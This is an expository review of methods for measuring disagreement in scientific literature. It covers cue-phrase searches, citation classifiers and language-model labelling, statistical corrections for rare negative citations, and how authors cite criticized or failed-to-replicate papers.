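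The original title was *Measuring Disagreement in Science*, which the reviewers considered an overstatement. They preferred "scientific literature" to "science", because scientists also argue at conferences and elsewhere, and "disagreement in citation contexts" to "disagreement", because the search covers only sentences with citations. The authors changed "Measuring" to "Investigating" and accepted "scientific literature", but they thought that mentioning citation contexts would put off general readers. This compromise seems reasonable for a title, but anyone who quotes the 0.31% should still say that it refers only to sentences with citations, especially as studies that use trained software report higher shares of negative citations, from about 0.8% to 2.4%.

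For a single dispute, it is probably better to search broadly, the opposite of what Lamers and colleagues did. A thousand papers on coffee and cancer would contain about 30,000 citing sentences. At the biomedical rate, the 23 queries would return roughly 125 of them. All 13 signal terms without filters would return about 900, which one person could read in a few days. The reader can discard false matches by hand but can't recover sentences that the search missed.

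### Papers about debates

Papers about debates and conflicts often match the queries even when they don't express scientific disagreement. Lamers and colleagues excluded phrases such as "parliamentary debate" and "public debate" but missed others, including "presidential debate". One reviewer checked the matches from the journal *Electoral Studies* by hand and judged 37% of them false. Lamers and colleagues agreed that this was a problem and said that future users could easily exclude such phrases. They did not change their own queries because they wanted the results to reflect exactly what the coders had tested.

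The errors are concentrated in any ranking of individual papers. Of the ten papers with the most matching sentences, seven are about debates, controversies or conflicts as a subject. Two of these concern debating as a teaching method, and another re-examines the televised debates of the 1960 US presidential election. The ten papers cited most often in matching sentences include a geological study by Debat and colleagues. Of the 50 sentences that cite it, 45 matched because the search counted the surname as "debate".

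But the second list also revealed a real dispute that the search had not specifically targeted. Six of the ten papers are about the North China Craton, an ancient block of the Earth's crust. One group of geologists believes that the craton's eastern and western parts collided about 1.85 billion years ago, and another puts the collision at about 2.5 billion.

Many of the matching sentences cite both groups together and say only that the timing remains controversial. The reviewers called this "agreeing on disagreement", because an author who cites a review to show that a controversy exists agrees with the review. Lamers and colleagues replied that this is community-level disagreement and still shows that a field is divided. But they accepted that the citing author may not reject the cited paper, and changed their wording from papers that "received disagreement citations" to papers "cited in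 the context of disagreement".

### Which comparisons hold up

The higher rate in the social sciences than in the physical sciences probably reflects a real difference. If the error rate in *Electoral Studies* applied to all of the social sciences and humanities, which is surely too pessimistic, their rate would fall from 0.61% to about 0.38%. That is still more than twice the 0.15% for the physical sciences and engineering, but it is below the 0.41% for biomedicine, so it is less certain that the social sciences and humanities rank above biomedicine.

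Differences in vocabulary between fields are harder to correct for. Physicists and engineers favour "disagree", biomedical authors favour "controversy", and life and earth scientists favour "debate". All five "controversy" queries and four of the five "debate" queries passed the validity test, but only two of the five "disagree" queries did. The final measure may therefore understate disagreement in physics.

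Fields also differ in how openly people object. In many humanities subjects, authors customarily present their arguments as attacks on earlier ones, which the linguist Deborah Tannen calls "agonism". An engineer with a better result may just report it and let readers notice that it beats the old one. The gap that remains after the pessimistic correction above would disappear if the search caught physical scientists' disagreements only about 40% as often as social scientists'. Nobody has measured recall in either field, so this can't be ruled out.

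Comparisons within a field are more reliable because the groups being compared use roughly the same vocabulary. The self-citation gap is the best example. The decline in the physical sciences is also fairly good evidence that what people wrote changed, since it appears at both cutoffs, but its cause is unclear. The rates are not reliable enough to rank journals, small subfields or individual papers without reading the sentences. The tenfold gap between the social sciences and mathematics and computer science is also unreliable, for the reasons above.

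### Counting words of uncertainty

An older approach looks for uncertainty in general and treats conflicting evidence as one source of it. In *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, Chen, Song and Heo (2017) searched Elsevier's collection for items containing at least one of five words: "conflicting", "contradictory", "inconsistent", "discrepant" and "irreconcilable". At least one of these words appeared in 32% of items in psychology, 26% in social science, 13% in computer science, 7% in mathematics, 6% in physics and astronomy, and 4% in chemistry.

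These percentages are far higher than those of Lamers and colleagues, mainly because they count whole papers. A single "inconsistent" anywhere in a paper is enough for it to be counted, even if the word describes the paper's own data. Both studies place the social sciences near the top, which gives that result some independent support. They differ on the lowest-ranked fields, with the five-word search placing chemistry and physics below mathematics and computer science, and Lamers and colleagues placing the physical sciences above them.

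Chen and colleagues also tried to expand a list of 61 words automatically with word2vec, software that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. It produced 393 candidates, and two judges both accepted 151 of them. Their kappa was only 0.43, perhaps because they judged each word without seeing it in a sentence. "Consistent" was among the closest neighbours of "inconsistent", since both words appear in the same kinds of sentence ("our results are consistent with..."). A list built this way therefore needs a human check, or it will count agreement as disagreement.

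The same study gives a reason not to treat ordinary hedges such as "may" as signs of disagreement. Chen and colleagues compared about 35,500 sentences from virus research that mentioned conflicting findings with a similar number that did not. "Inconclusive" was 42 times as common in the conflicting set. "May" was only about twice as common, and "could" and "appear" were less common.

*Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) describes UnScientify, a more recent program that looks at sentence structure as well as words. It uses up to 89 patterns in 12 groups, one of which covers disagreement. After finding a match, it checks whether the rest of the sentence cancels the doubt, as in "high correlation scores confirm hypothesis H3". It then identifies whether the uncertainty is the authors' own or comes from earlier studies. This last step could help with sentences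 like the one Lamers and colleagues had to reject by hand because it described conflicting results within a single study.

UnScientify classified 80.8% of 975 test sentences correctly, and the best of the language models it was compared with scored 79.9%. Ningrum and colleagues conclude that UnScientify outperformed the models, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The generative models tested were also early ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The stronger argument for using patterns is that a researcher can see exactly which words triggered a match.

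### When writing habits change

Researchers now write many papers with the help of language models, which makes it harder to interpret changes in word counts over time. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, compared machine-learning papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found that hedging had declined by 23%. They attribute this to writing with language models. The comparison can't establish the cause, partly because the later set includes two conferences that are missing from the earlier one. Even so, the decline probably doesn't reflect an equally large and sudden rise in researchers' certainty.

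Language models may also affect the words papers use to disagree. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers on language processing from 2025 and removed the citing sentences one at a time. They asked six language models to write a replacement for each, based on the sentences on either side and some details about the paper. Another model then labelled both the originals and the replacements as supporting, contrasting or neutral. Contrasting sentences made up 19% of the originals but only 10.7% to 17.2% of the replacements. When the original was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, and it was supporting in 12.5% to 31%.

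The 19% is not comparable with the 0.06% for mathematics and computer science, because Liu and colleagues count a citation as contrasting even if the cited work is just a baseline that the new method improves on. In their test, the models also had to guess what the missing sentence said, whereas an author who asks a model to polish a draft supplies the criticism. So the effect on published papers is probably smaller, though it should be in the same direction.

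The data of Lamers and colleagues end before any of this began. If their search is extended to recent years, the rate will probably fall somewhat even if researchers disagree as much as ever. One check is to run the same queries on a few disputes where reading the papers by hand shows that positions have not changed. If the rate falls there too, the cause is probably a change in how researchers write.

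## Classifying citations with trained models and language models

A cue-phrase search accepts or rejects a sentence based on one or two terms. A *classifier* is software that uses all the words in a citing sentence to assign it to a class. Studies of disagreement often use three classes: *supporting* ("Our results confirm the association that MacMahon and colleagues reported"), *contrasting* ("Unlike MacMahon and colleagues, we found no association"), and *mentioning* ("MacMahon and colleagues studied coffee and pancreatic cancer").

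To train a classifier, researchers define the classes and have people label thousands of sentences. The software then identifies which features are more common in one class than in the others. One simple method, *naive Bayes*, starts from how common a class is and adjusts for each word. Suppose 2% of the labelled sentences are negative, so the odds that a new sentence is negative are 2 to 98. If "inconsistent" appears in 10% of negative sentences and 0.1% of the rest, finding it multiplies the odds by 100, which raises the probability to 67%. If the sentence also contains "reports", and that word is twice as common in negative sentences as in the rest, the odds double and the probability rises to 80%.

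The method is naive because it treats the words as independent of one another. In its basic form it also ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "consistent with Smith but not with Jones" from "consistent with Jones but not with Smith".

Newer classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large body of text. Researchers can *fine-tune* a model such as SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, by training it further on labelled citing sentences. They can also *prompt* a general language model without further training, by giving it definitions of the labels, the citing sentence and perhaps a few labelled examples, and asking for a label.

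### From twelve classes to three

*Automatic classification of citation function* (Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar, 2006) sorted citations in computational linguistics papers into 12 classes: one for stated weaknesses of the cited work, four for contrasts and comparisons, six for agreement or use, and one for anything neutral or unclear. Labellers had to point to the wording that justified each label, and could not rely on their knowledge of the field or the authors. Its three authors labelled 548 citations with a kappa of 0.72, which is good for so many classes, but they had designed the scheme themselves, as had Lamers and colleagues.

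Their software gave each new citation the label of the most similar ones in the training set, comparing cue phrases, verb tense, position in the paper and other features. It matched the human label 77% of the time, but labeling every citation neutral would have matched about 63% of the time. It found only 49% of the stated weaknesses and 19% of the cases in which authors called their own work better than the cited work.

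Critical citations are hard to identify partly because authors often cite a paper, describe it, and criticize it only some sentences later. In papers that Teufel had labelled earlier, 69% of the sentences stating a contrast with other work did not contain the citation. Authors also soften their criticism, which Teufel and colleagues call "meekness".

In *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) used only two classes but a far larger collection. Immunologists labelled 15,000 citations from the *Journal of Immunology* as negative if they reported a failure to replicate earlier results, or a disagreement or inconsistency with earlier results or theory, and as "objective" otherwise. A naive Bayes classifier then classified all 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles from 1998 to 2007, 18,304 of them (2.4%) as negative.

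About 84% of these citations were in results and discussion sections, compared with 42% of the objective ones. The papers they criticized had more citations than average. The critics tended to have close professional ties to the cited authors (as coauthors of their coauthors, for example) but not to work near them. Compared with similar papers, the criticized ones lost only a few citations, and only after eight years or more. Random errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the classifier was evidently detecting something real, but its estimate of the overall share of such citations could still be wrong.

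The commercial index scite applies the three-class scheme to most of science, using a neural network trained to sort citing sentences into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. The index displays each sentence next to its label. An early version covered more than 800 million citation statements from about 23 million full-text articles. Scite's developers first called the contrasting class "disputing". A paper can report contrasting evidence without disputing anyone's work, so the newer name is more accurate, and the number of contrasting citations is not a count of disputes.

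### Why the published shares differ

Estimates of the negative share run from under 1% to about a fifth.

| Source | What counts as negative | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamers and colleagues | Matches one of 23 tested queries | All fields | 0.31% |
| scite | Gives contrasting evidence | Many fields | About 0.8% |
| Catalini and colleagues, by hand | Disagreement, inconsistency or failed replication | Mathematics | 1.7% |
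| Catalini and colleagues, by classifier | The same | Immunology | 2.4% |
| Teufel and colleagues | Stated weakness, or own work called better | Computational linguistics | 4.1% |
| Teufel and colleagues | The same, plus neutral contrasts | Computational linguistics | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Any contrast, including with a baseline | Language processing | 19% |

Much of the range comes from how studies define a negative citation. The immunologists classified as negative a citation that begins "However, our findings differ from those of Yan and colleagues". It would not count as negative in *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, which examines citations to research on face masks and COVID-19. In that study, a negative citation must criticize the cited work or argue that people have misinterpreted it, so reporting conflicting results is not enough.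 The immunologists' definition is better for estimating how divided a literature is, while the stricter one is better for finding papers that authors want their readers to discount.

In computing, comparisons with baselines matter most. A paper that reports a system scoring three points higher than an earlier one does not dispute the earlier paper, whose results may be correct. Teufel and colleagues put these cases in a separate class, which held 1.0% of citations. Excluding them lowers the negative share from 4.1% to 3.1%. Such comparisons probably make up a good part of the 19% that Liu and colleagues found. A study of disputes in machine learning needs a separate label for "improves on", because otherwise it will mostly count reports of better scores.

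Fields differ too, but perhaps less than the cue-phrase results suggest. The 1.7% for mathematics comes from 2,860 citations in the journal *PLOS ONE*, which Catalini and colleagues classified by hand. The cue-phrase rate for mathematics and computer science was 0.06%. *PLOS ONE* may not be typical of mathematics, and the definitions differ, but a rate nearly thirty times as high suggests that the cue phrases missed most of the disagreement there.

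The result can depend on the unit counted. The 18,304 negative citations in immunology are 2.4% of all citations, but 7.1% of the cited papers received at least one, and 31% of the citing articles contained at least one. The negative citations were concentrated in this minority of articles, which averaged nearly four each. Articles made about 48 citations on average, so if the negative ones had been scattered at random, about 69% of articles would have contained at least one. The concentration may partly be because a sentence that disputes three papers counts as three negative citations.

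### When only 2% of citations are negative

A classifier can be very accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the citations it flags. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 citations are truly negative, and that the classifier flags 80% of these (its recall) and correctly leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). It would classify about 98% of all citations correctly, but it would flag 160 negative citations and 196 others, so 55% of its flags would be wrong.

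| | Truly negative | Not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 196 | 356 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,604 | 9,644 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 3.56% of the citations as negative, nearly twice the true share, and only 45% of the flags are right. Its overall accuracy is 97.6%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 98%, so overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging a classifier of negative citations.

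The true share can be recovered if recall and specificity are known. The flagged citations consist of the negative ones that the classifier caught and the others that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 / 0.78, which is 2%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

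The earlier correction for cue phrases, measured rate × precision / recall, also gives 2% here. But precision depends on how common negative citations are. If their true share doubled to 4%, the same classifier's precision would rise from 45% to about 63%. A researcher who still used 45% would underestimate the increase. The new formula uses recall and specificity, which need not change with the share of negative citations, so it is safer for comparing periods or fields.

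Its weakness is that it requires a very precise estimate of specificity. With the same 3.56% flagged, a specificity of 97% would imply a true share of 0.7%, and 99% would imply 3.2%. Checking 500 non-negative citations by hand estimates a specificity of 98% only to within about 1.2 percentage points, so a reliable estimate needs several thousand.

The 2.4% for immunology is the share that the software flagged, so it has the same problem. If recall was 80%, the true share would be about 0.5% with a specificity of 98%, 1.8% with 99%, and 3% with no false positives. "Low single digits at most" is a fair reading of the result, which isn't precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

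Small changes in specificity can also create false trends. If specificity fell from 98% to 97% because writing habits changed, the flagged share would rise from 3.56% to 4.54%. Disagreement would appear to have grown by more than a quarter even though it had stayed the same.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so more than half the links in a map of who disputes whom would still be wrong. For a single dispute, a researcher can discard the false flags by hand, as with cue phrases. In the earlier example of a thousand coffee papers, that would mean checking about 1,070 flagged sentences.

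Estimating how many negative citations the classifier missed is harder, because only 40 of the 9,644 unflagged citations are negative and a random sample of 500 would contain about two. It is better to sample more heavily from unflagged sentences that contain a cue phrase or that the classifier nearly flagged, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### How well language models do

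Most recent tests use two collections of labelled citations. SciCite has about 11,000, divided into background, method and comparison of results. ACL-ARC has about 2,000 from computational linguistics, divided into six classes, including "compares or contrasts". The usual score is *macro-F1*. F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

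In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) prompted 12 open-weight models to classify citations. The best, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored about 0.78 on SciCite and in the mid-0.60s on ACL-ARC. The form of the prompt mattered a great deal. Among the top-scoring 5% of settings on SciCite, 93% presented the classes as multiple-choice options, and only 3% gave the model no examples.

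Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, compared prompting with fine-tuning. Their best prompted model scored 0.76 on SciCite and 0.62 on ACL-ARC, while a fine-tuned SciBERT-type model scored 0.85 and 0.70. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were 22 to 653 times slower than the fastest model and no more accurate. A small trained classifier is therefore probably the better choice for anyone who already has a few thousand labelled citations. The ACL-ARC comparison is uncertain, though, because it uses only 92 test sentences, and retraining the same model gave scores from 0.64 to 0.76.

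These models were all fairly small and well below the best available in late 2026, which may do considerably better. Even a higher score on these two collections would be weak evidence that a model can identify disputes, because neither collection has a class for criticism. The closest class, "compares or contrasts", includes neutral comparisons. Bezerra and Amancio found that one model, gpt-oss-20b, labelled 43 of 80 "compares or contrasts" cases as background. The 80 cases were 20 sentences, each classified four times with different numbers of examples. If larger samples show the same tendency, an uncorrected count would understate how often authors contrast their work with that of others.

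Their main experiment tested whether a model needs the citing sentence. Abstracts and author lists are much easier to obtain, and a model's training data might let it guess why people cite a famous paper. They gave eight models the sentence alone, the sentence with the abstracts and authors of both papers, the abstracts alone, or the author lists alone.

Every model did better with the citing sentence than without it. On SciCite, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.73 to 0.76 with the sentence alone, about 0.42 with abstracts and 0.25 to 0.35 with author lists. Adding abstracts and authors to the sentence usually didn't help. The models were also no better at classifying citations from author lists when the cited paper was famous, so memory does not seem to replace the text. Researchers who have only reference lists and abstracts therefore can't use these models to find negative citations.

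The experiment did not test whether models also need the surrounding sentences. Including the whole paragraph would be sensible, because Teufel and colleagues often found the contrast in a different sentence from the citation.

### Choosing a model and combining several

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and the choice between them can change a study's conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, February 2026) used eight language models to repeat the labelling for two published studies. One was a trial of a literacy programme, which had found an effect of 0.44 using human graders' scores of children's essays. With the models' scores, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention the country's officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight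 models reversed this result.

Yang and Wang illustrate the problem by simulating a drug trial in which software reads patients' notes for side effects. The least accurate of three programs gives the estimate closest to the drug's true effect on side effects, which is 1.0. That program is 85% accurate, makes its errors at random, and gives an estimate of 0.62. The other two are both about 94% accurate. One tends to miss side effects among patients who took the drug and gives 0.37, while the other tends to miss them among the other patients and gives 1.43.

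The same thing could easily happen with citations as with essays and television news. Suppose a classifier with a specificity of 98% catches 90% of the blunt criticism in papers from the 1990s and 60% of the more polite criticism in papers from the 2010s. Even if 2% of citations were negative in both periods, the share it flagged would fall from 3.8% to 3.2%. To correct for this, the researcher has to estimate recall and specificity separately for each period, and for each camp if the study compares camps, rather than apply a single correction to the whole collection.

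Yang and Wang recommend choosing the model before seeing the results, repeating the analysis with several others, and using human labels on part of the data to correct systematic errors. The human labels matter most, because several models can share a bias.

Combining different models helps more than running one model repeatedly. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026), Romanov, Bax and Niederer had seven leading models and two scientists check ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue against 23 reporting criteria, such as whether the authors had sampled enough specimens. On the items where the scientists agreed, the majority answer from five runs of one model matched theirs at most 89.2% of the time. The majority answer from three different models matched 92.1% of the time, and from five different models 93.3%.

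The gain is much smaller than it would be if the models made unrelated mistakes. Five independent models that were each right 89% of the time would produce a correct majority about 99% of the time. The shortfall could be because the models tend to make mistakes on the same items, or because the two scientists were sometimes both wrong. In another part of the study, nearly all the models disagreed with an expert-made dataset in the same places, and the errors turned out to be in the dataset.

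Repeated runs of one model are still useful for finding doubtful answers. When all five runs agreed, their answer matched the scientists' 93.2% of the time, compared with 55.2% when the runs split three to two. A researcher could accept the unanimous labels and read the remaining items. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy because they exclude the 20.9% of items on which the scientists disagreed. The task also differed from classifying citations, since the model extracted information from whole papers and "yes" answers were far more common than negative citations usually are.

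### Citations with more than one reading

All these methods assume that a citation has a correct label. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert questioned this in 1977, using a footnote by Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra. The footnote said that Derek Price had introduced a distinction between "references" and "citations", and that Gilbert and Steve Woolgar had then "reiterated" it. This looks like routine credit, but Gilbert suggested that it could also be a veiled rebuke, and therefore a negative citation, because he and Woolgar had drawn the distinction without citing Price for it.

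Simons (February 2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, had GPT-5 classify the footnote 30 times from its wording alone. The model always classified it as "supplementary", meaning background or a passing mention. Simons then supplied the full texts, asked for five alternative readings in each of 90 runs, and sorted the 450 results into 21 recurring themes. In 16% of the readings, the footnote played down what Gilbert and Woolgar had written, and in 2% it challenged them. The themes also varied with the prompt. For example, readings in which the footnote was there to teach newcomers appeared only when the prompt had given teaching as an example.

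Simons concludes that some citations have several defensible readings, and that researchers should study this variety instead of treating it as error. His experiment is weak evidence for how common such citations are, because it covers one footnote, which he chose because it was hard, and the prompt required five different readings whether or not five good ones existed. A citation such as "Unlike MacMahon and colleagues, we found no association" leaves much less room for interpretation.

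The 30 identical answers are more worrying for anyone counting negative citations. They show that a model can give the same label every time to a citation that informed readers would dispute, so accepting every unanimous label would leave such cases undetected. Because negative citations are rare, a few ambiguous ones could greatly change their measured share. If 2% of citations are clearly negative and another 2% could be read either way, the negative share is anywhere from 2% to 4%.

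Teufel and colleagues avoided most of this by counting only explicit criticism. That makes the labels easier to reproduce but leaves out veiled criticism, which may be more common in some fields than in others. A researcher who wants to include it could add an "unclear" label, have people who know the field read those citations, and report the negative share with and without them.

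## How much criticism shows up in citations

Even a perfect classifier can find only the criticism that authors write down when they cite a paper. Citation-based measures assume that when researchers learn of a serious objection to a paper, some of them will mention it or stop citing the paper. One way to test this assumption is to take papers that someone has publicly criticized or contradicted and see what later authors did.

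### Critical letters

Many journals publish short articles criticizing a paper they recently published. *Nature* calls them "matters arising", and in the physics journals their titles begin "Comment on". Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) call them *critical letters* in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*. They collected 3,144 letters about 2,788 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the Physical Review journals of the American Physical Society (APS).

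One member of the team read 214 recent letters from the three general journals to check that they were criticism. In *Science*, 95% of the letters cast doubt on at least one claim in the original paper, as did 90% in *Nature*. The figure for *PNAS* was lower, but the paper gives it variously as 65%, 73% and 75%. About two-thirds of the letters in *Nature* and *Science* also contained new evidence, such as a reanalysis of the data. Few forms of criticism are this explicit, so if criticism shows up in citations at all, the criticism in these letters should.

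Critics tend to pick prominent papers, so comparing criticized papers with the average paper would be misleading. In the general journals, the criticized papers ranked around the 67th percentile for early citations. Chen and colleagues therefore matched each criticized paper with an uncriticized one from the same journal and broad field. Both had to be published in the same quarter of the year, at most one year apart, and have nearly the same number of citations by the year the letter appeared. From the papers that qualified, the team chose the one with the closest *propensity score*, a paper's estimated chance of receiving a letter given these characteristics. This produced 1,583 pairs.

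For each paper they then calculated

growth = total citations three years after the letter / citations when the letter appeared.

A paper that went from 10 citations to 40 would have a growth of 4. In four of the five groups of journals, growth did not differ significantly between the criticized papers and their partners. In the fifth, Physical Review A to E, the criticized papers had slightly higher growth, but Chen and colleagues note that this difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

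These results rule out a large, quick loss of citations, but not a modest one. The comparison for *Nature* has only 143 pairs, and the reported figures imply that growth could be as much as 0.46 lower for the criticized papers. If a paper would otherwise have gone from 10 citations to 40, that means losing about 5 of the 30 new ones, or 15%. For *Physical Review Letters*, with 558 pairs, the same paper could lose at most about 2. When the team matched *Nature* papers less strictly on citations, the criticized ones fell significantly behind. Three years may also be too short to detect a loss, since the immunology papers that Catalini and colleagues studied lost citations only after eight years or more.

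Most later authors didn't mention the letters either. In the first few years, only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticized article from the general journals also cited the letter, compared with about 15% for the APS journals. Both shares then declined. Papers that cite a letter don't necessarily accept its criticism. Chen and colleagues mention one critique that authors often cited to support the article it criticized.

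They think the main reason is that most people who cite the paper have never seen the letter. Papers that cite both tend to be closer in topic to the criticized paper, and letters get far fewer tweets and news stories than the papers they criticize. This explanation is plausible, but specialists may also have more reason to mention a letter they know about, so the pattern doesn't show whether other researchers are unaware of the letter or see no reason to cite it. Either way, someone measuring disagreement who excludes letters from a search will miss the objection, because most later papers won't repeat it.

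### Contradicting trials and failed replications

A large new study that contradicts the original is harder to reasonably dismiss than a weak letter. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, studied citations to two 1993 papers that linked vitamin E supplements to a roughly 40% lower risk of heart disease. In 2000, a large randomized trial called HOPE found no benefit. In 2004, a pooled analysis of several trials found that high doses slightly increased the risk of death. Tatsioni and her coauthors rated the stance on vitamin E in 165 articles that cited the 1993 papers.

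| Year of citing article | Articles rated | Favorable | Equivocal | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 53 | 77.4% | 20.8% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 56 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 2005 | 56 | 50.0% | 16.1% | 33.9% |

Tatsioni and colleagues emphasize that half the articles citing the vitamin E papers were still favorable in 2005, but the number of favorable articles had fallen much further than their share. The team sampled every third citing article from 1997 and every one from 2005. Adjusted for that sampling, favorable articles fell from about 123 to 28, while unfavorable ones rose only from about 3 to 19. Some of the decline is normal ageing, since citations to everything the same journal published in 1993 had fallen to 55% of their 1997 level by 2006. Citations to the vitamin E papers, however, had fallen to 20%. Many researchers who lost faith in the claim probably stopped citing it,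 and a count of negative citations would miss them.

Among articles that still cited the 1993 papers after 2000, 10 of the 44 that also cited the HOPE trial were favorable to vitamin E, compared with 50 of the 68 that did not. (One of the paper's tables seems to swap these two groups.) Some authors may not have known about the trial, and others may have left it out because it didn't suit their argument.

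The share of favorable articles also depends on which paper's citations are sampled. When the team instead sampled 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE, only 21% were favorable to vitamin E. Each sample contains only articles citing one side's evidence, so neither 50% nor 21% is the share of the field that still believed in vitamin E. A search by topic avoids this problem.

Criticism may be even harder to find once a contradiction is old. Trials in the mid-1990s contradicted the claim that beta-carotene prevents cancer. Of the 16 articles that cited the best-known favorable review in 2006, ten still supported the claim, and none of those ten cited the main contradicting trial. The claim that estrogen prevents dementia was not contradicted until 2004, and 15 of the 29 articles from 2006 that still favored it cited the contradicting study. The evidence is thin, with only 16 articles on beta-carotene,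 but it suggests that supporters argue against a refutation while it is new and later leave it out.

Psychologists have seen something similar after failed replications, in which other researchers repeat a study but don't get the same result. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) chose five studies whose replications had samples 23 to 211 times as large and found essentially no effect. They read 604 articles that cited the original studies shortly before or after the replications.

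One of the original studies, published in 1988, reported that facial expressions influence feelings. After the replication, the share of its citations that were favorable fell from 88% to 78%, and the unfavorable share rose from zero to 7%. For a 1998 study of "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, the favorable share fell only from 79% to 77%. Only about a fifth of the articles that cited the ego-depletion study also cited its replication. For the facial-expression study, this proportion rose from 13% in 2017 to 41% in 2019. Across all five studies, 60 articles cited the replication and still cited the original favorably. About half of these defended the original, usually by arguing that the replication had used different methods.

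The exception was a little-cited 2014 study whose procedure the ego-depletion replication used. More than 88% of the articles that cited this study also cited the replication. Perhaps most readers of the 2014 study were specialists who followed the debate closely.

Looking only at papers that cite the original study also misses some of the reaction. By the end of 2019, 80 papers had cited the facial-expression replication, and 44 of them did not cite the original, from 1988. Some of these authors may have accepted the new result and seen no need to cite the old one, while others may have cited the replication only as an example of its method.

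Larger studies have compared citation counts without reading the citing sentences. In *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, Schafmeister (2021) examined 95 replications from one large project and found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) studied 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate. Failed replications reduced citations of the original articles by an estimated 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication.

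Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found that papers were cited less than expected after failing to replicate. They used the earlier citations, age and year of publication of 228 such papers to estimate how many citations they would otherwise have received. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the expected 24.1, and the gap widened over time.

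These results conflict less than they seem to. Clark and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the immediate drop takes about 100 papers that failed to replicate, and the two earlier studies each had fewer than 100 papers, even counting those that replicated successfully. A loss of 5% to 9% is also not far from 14%. However, Clark and colleagues did not compare the failed papers with papers that had not failed. Psychologists became more suspicious of older findings during the 2010s, which could have caused part of the decline.

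The drop in total citations also understates the loss of support, because the total includes citations that report the failure. Clark and colleagues quote earlier estimates that 3% to 12% of citations after a failed replication are negative. If nearly all citations were uncritical before the failure, a 14% drop in the total means that uncritical citations fell by 16% to 24%. So researchers react to failed replications partly by criticizing the original paper, but more by citing it less often. Measuring the reaction requires tracking both the number of citations and their content.

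### How citations change as a paper ages

Authors also cite a paper differently as it gets older, whether or not anyone has changed their mind about it. In *The changing role of cited papers over time*, Lin, van Eck and colleagues (2025) studied how 220,335 later papers cited 883 papers from 2000, each of which had at least 1,000 citations. The citing papers came from the same Elsevier collection that Lamers and colleagues used. They measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores text using a list of positive and negative words.

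From 2000 to 2016, the neutral share of the wording in citing sentences stayed above 90%. The negative share fell from 3.8% to 3.5%, while the positive share rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the average sentence's score rose from 0.04 to 0.11.

These percentages describe the wording inside sentences, so they are not comparable with the share of citations that are negative. VADER was also designed for social media, and would probably score "Heavy coffee drinkers had a higher risk of fatal cancer" as negative even if the author agreed with the cited paper. And because all the cited papers date from 2000, every citation made 16 years after publication comes from 2016. A general shift towards more positive writing could therefore explain why later citations are slightly more positive, so the trend is weak evidence that researchers came to accept these papers.

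The change in where authors cite these papers is much clearer. In 2000, 36% of the citations were in the first third of the citing paper and 37% were in the last third. By 2016, the figures were 56% and 19%. Authors also became less likely to mention one of these papers more than once, and more likely to cite it in a group with other papers. Lin and colleagues conclude that such papers gradually become general background.

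A shift in citations away from results and discussion sections could by itself make criticism look rarer. In immunology, the figures from Catalini and colleagues imply that about 4.7% of citations in those sections are negative, compared with 0.7% elsewhere. If the share of a paper's citations in those sections fell from a half to a quarter, its rate of negative citations would fall from about 2.7% to 1.7%, even with authors just as critical within each section. Comparing only citations from the same kind of section would remove most of this effect.

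Lamers and colleagues found that authors in the physical sciences dispute old papers more often than new ones. Their study included papers with few citations, and authors may sometimes cite an obscure old paper to correct it.

### When a language model writes the sentence

Language models now write some citing sentences, which may also change how much criticism citations contain. In the experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues had six models write replacements for citing sentences in language-processing papers, and all six wrote fewer contrasting sentences than the human authors had.

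The papers first appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the missing sentences. Each model received the neighbouring sentences, the paper's title, the conference, the section heading and the number of works to cite. In one case, the missing sentence was a claim that language models fail to achieve a working "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with the claim that models can show abilities like this, and cited a different paper.

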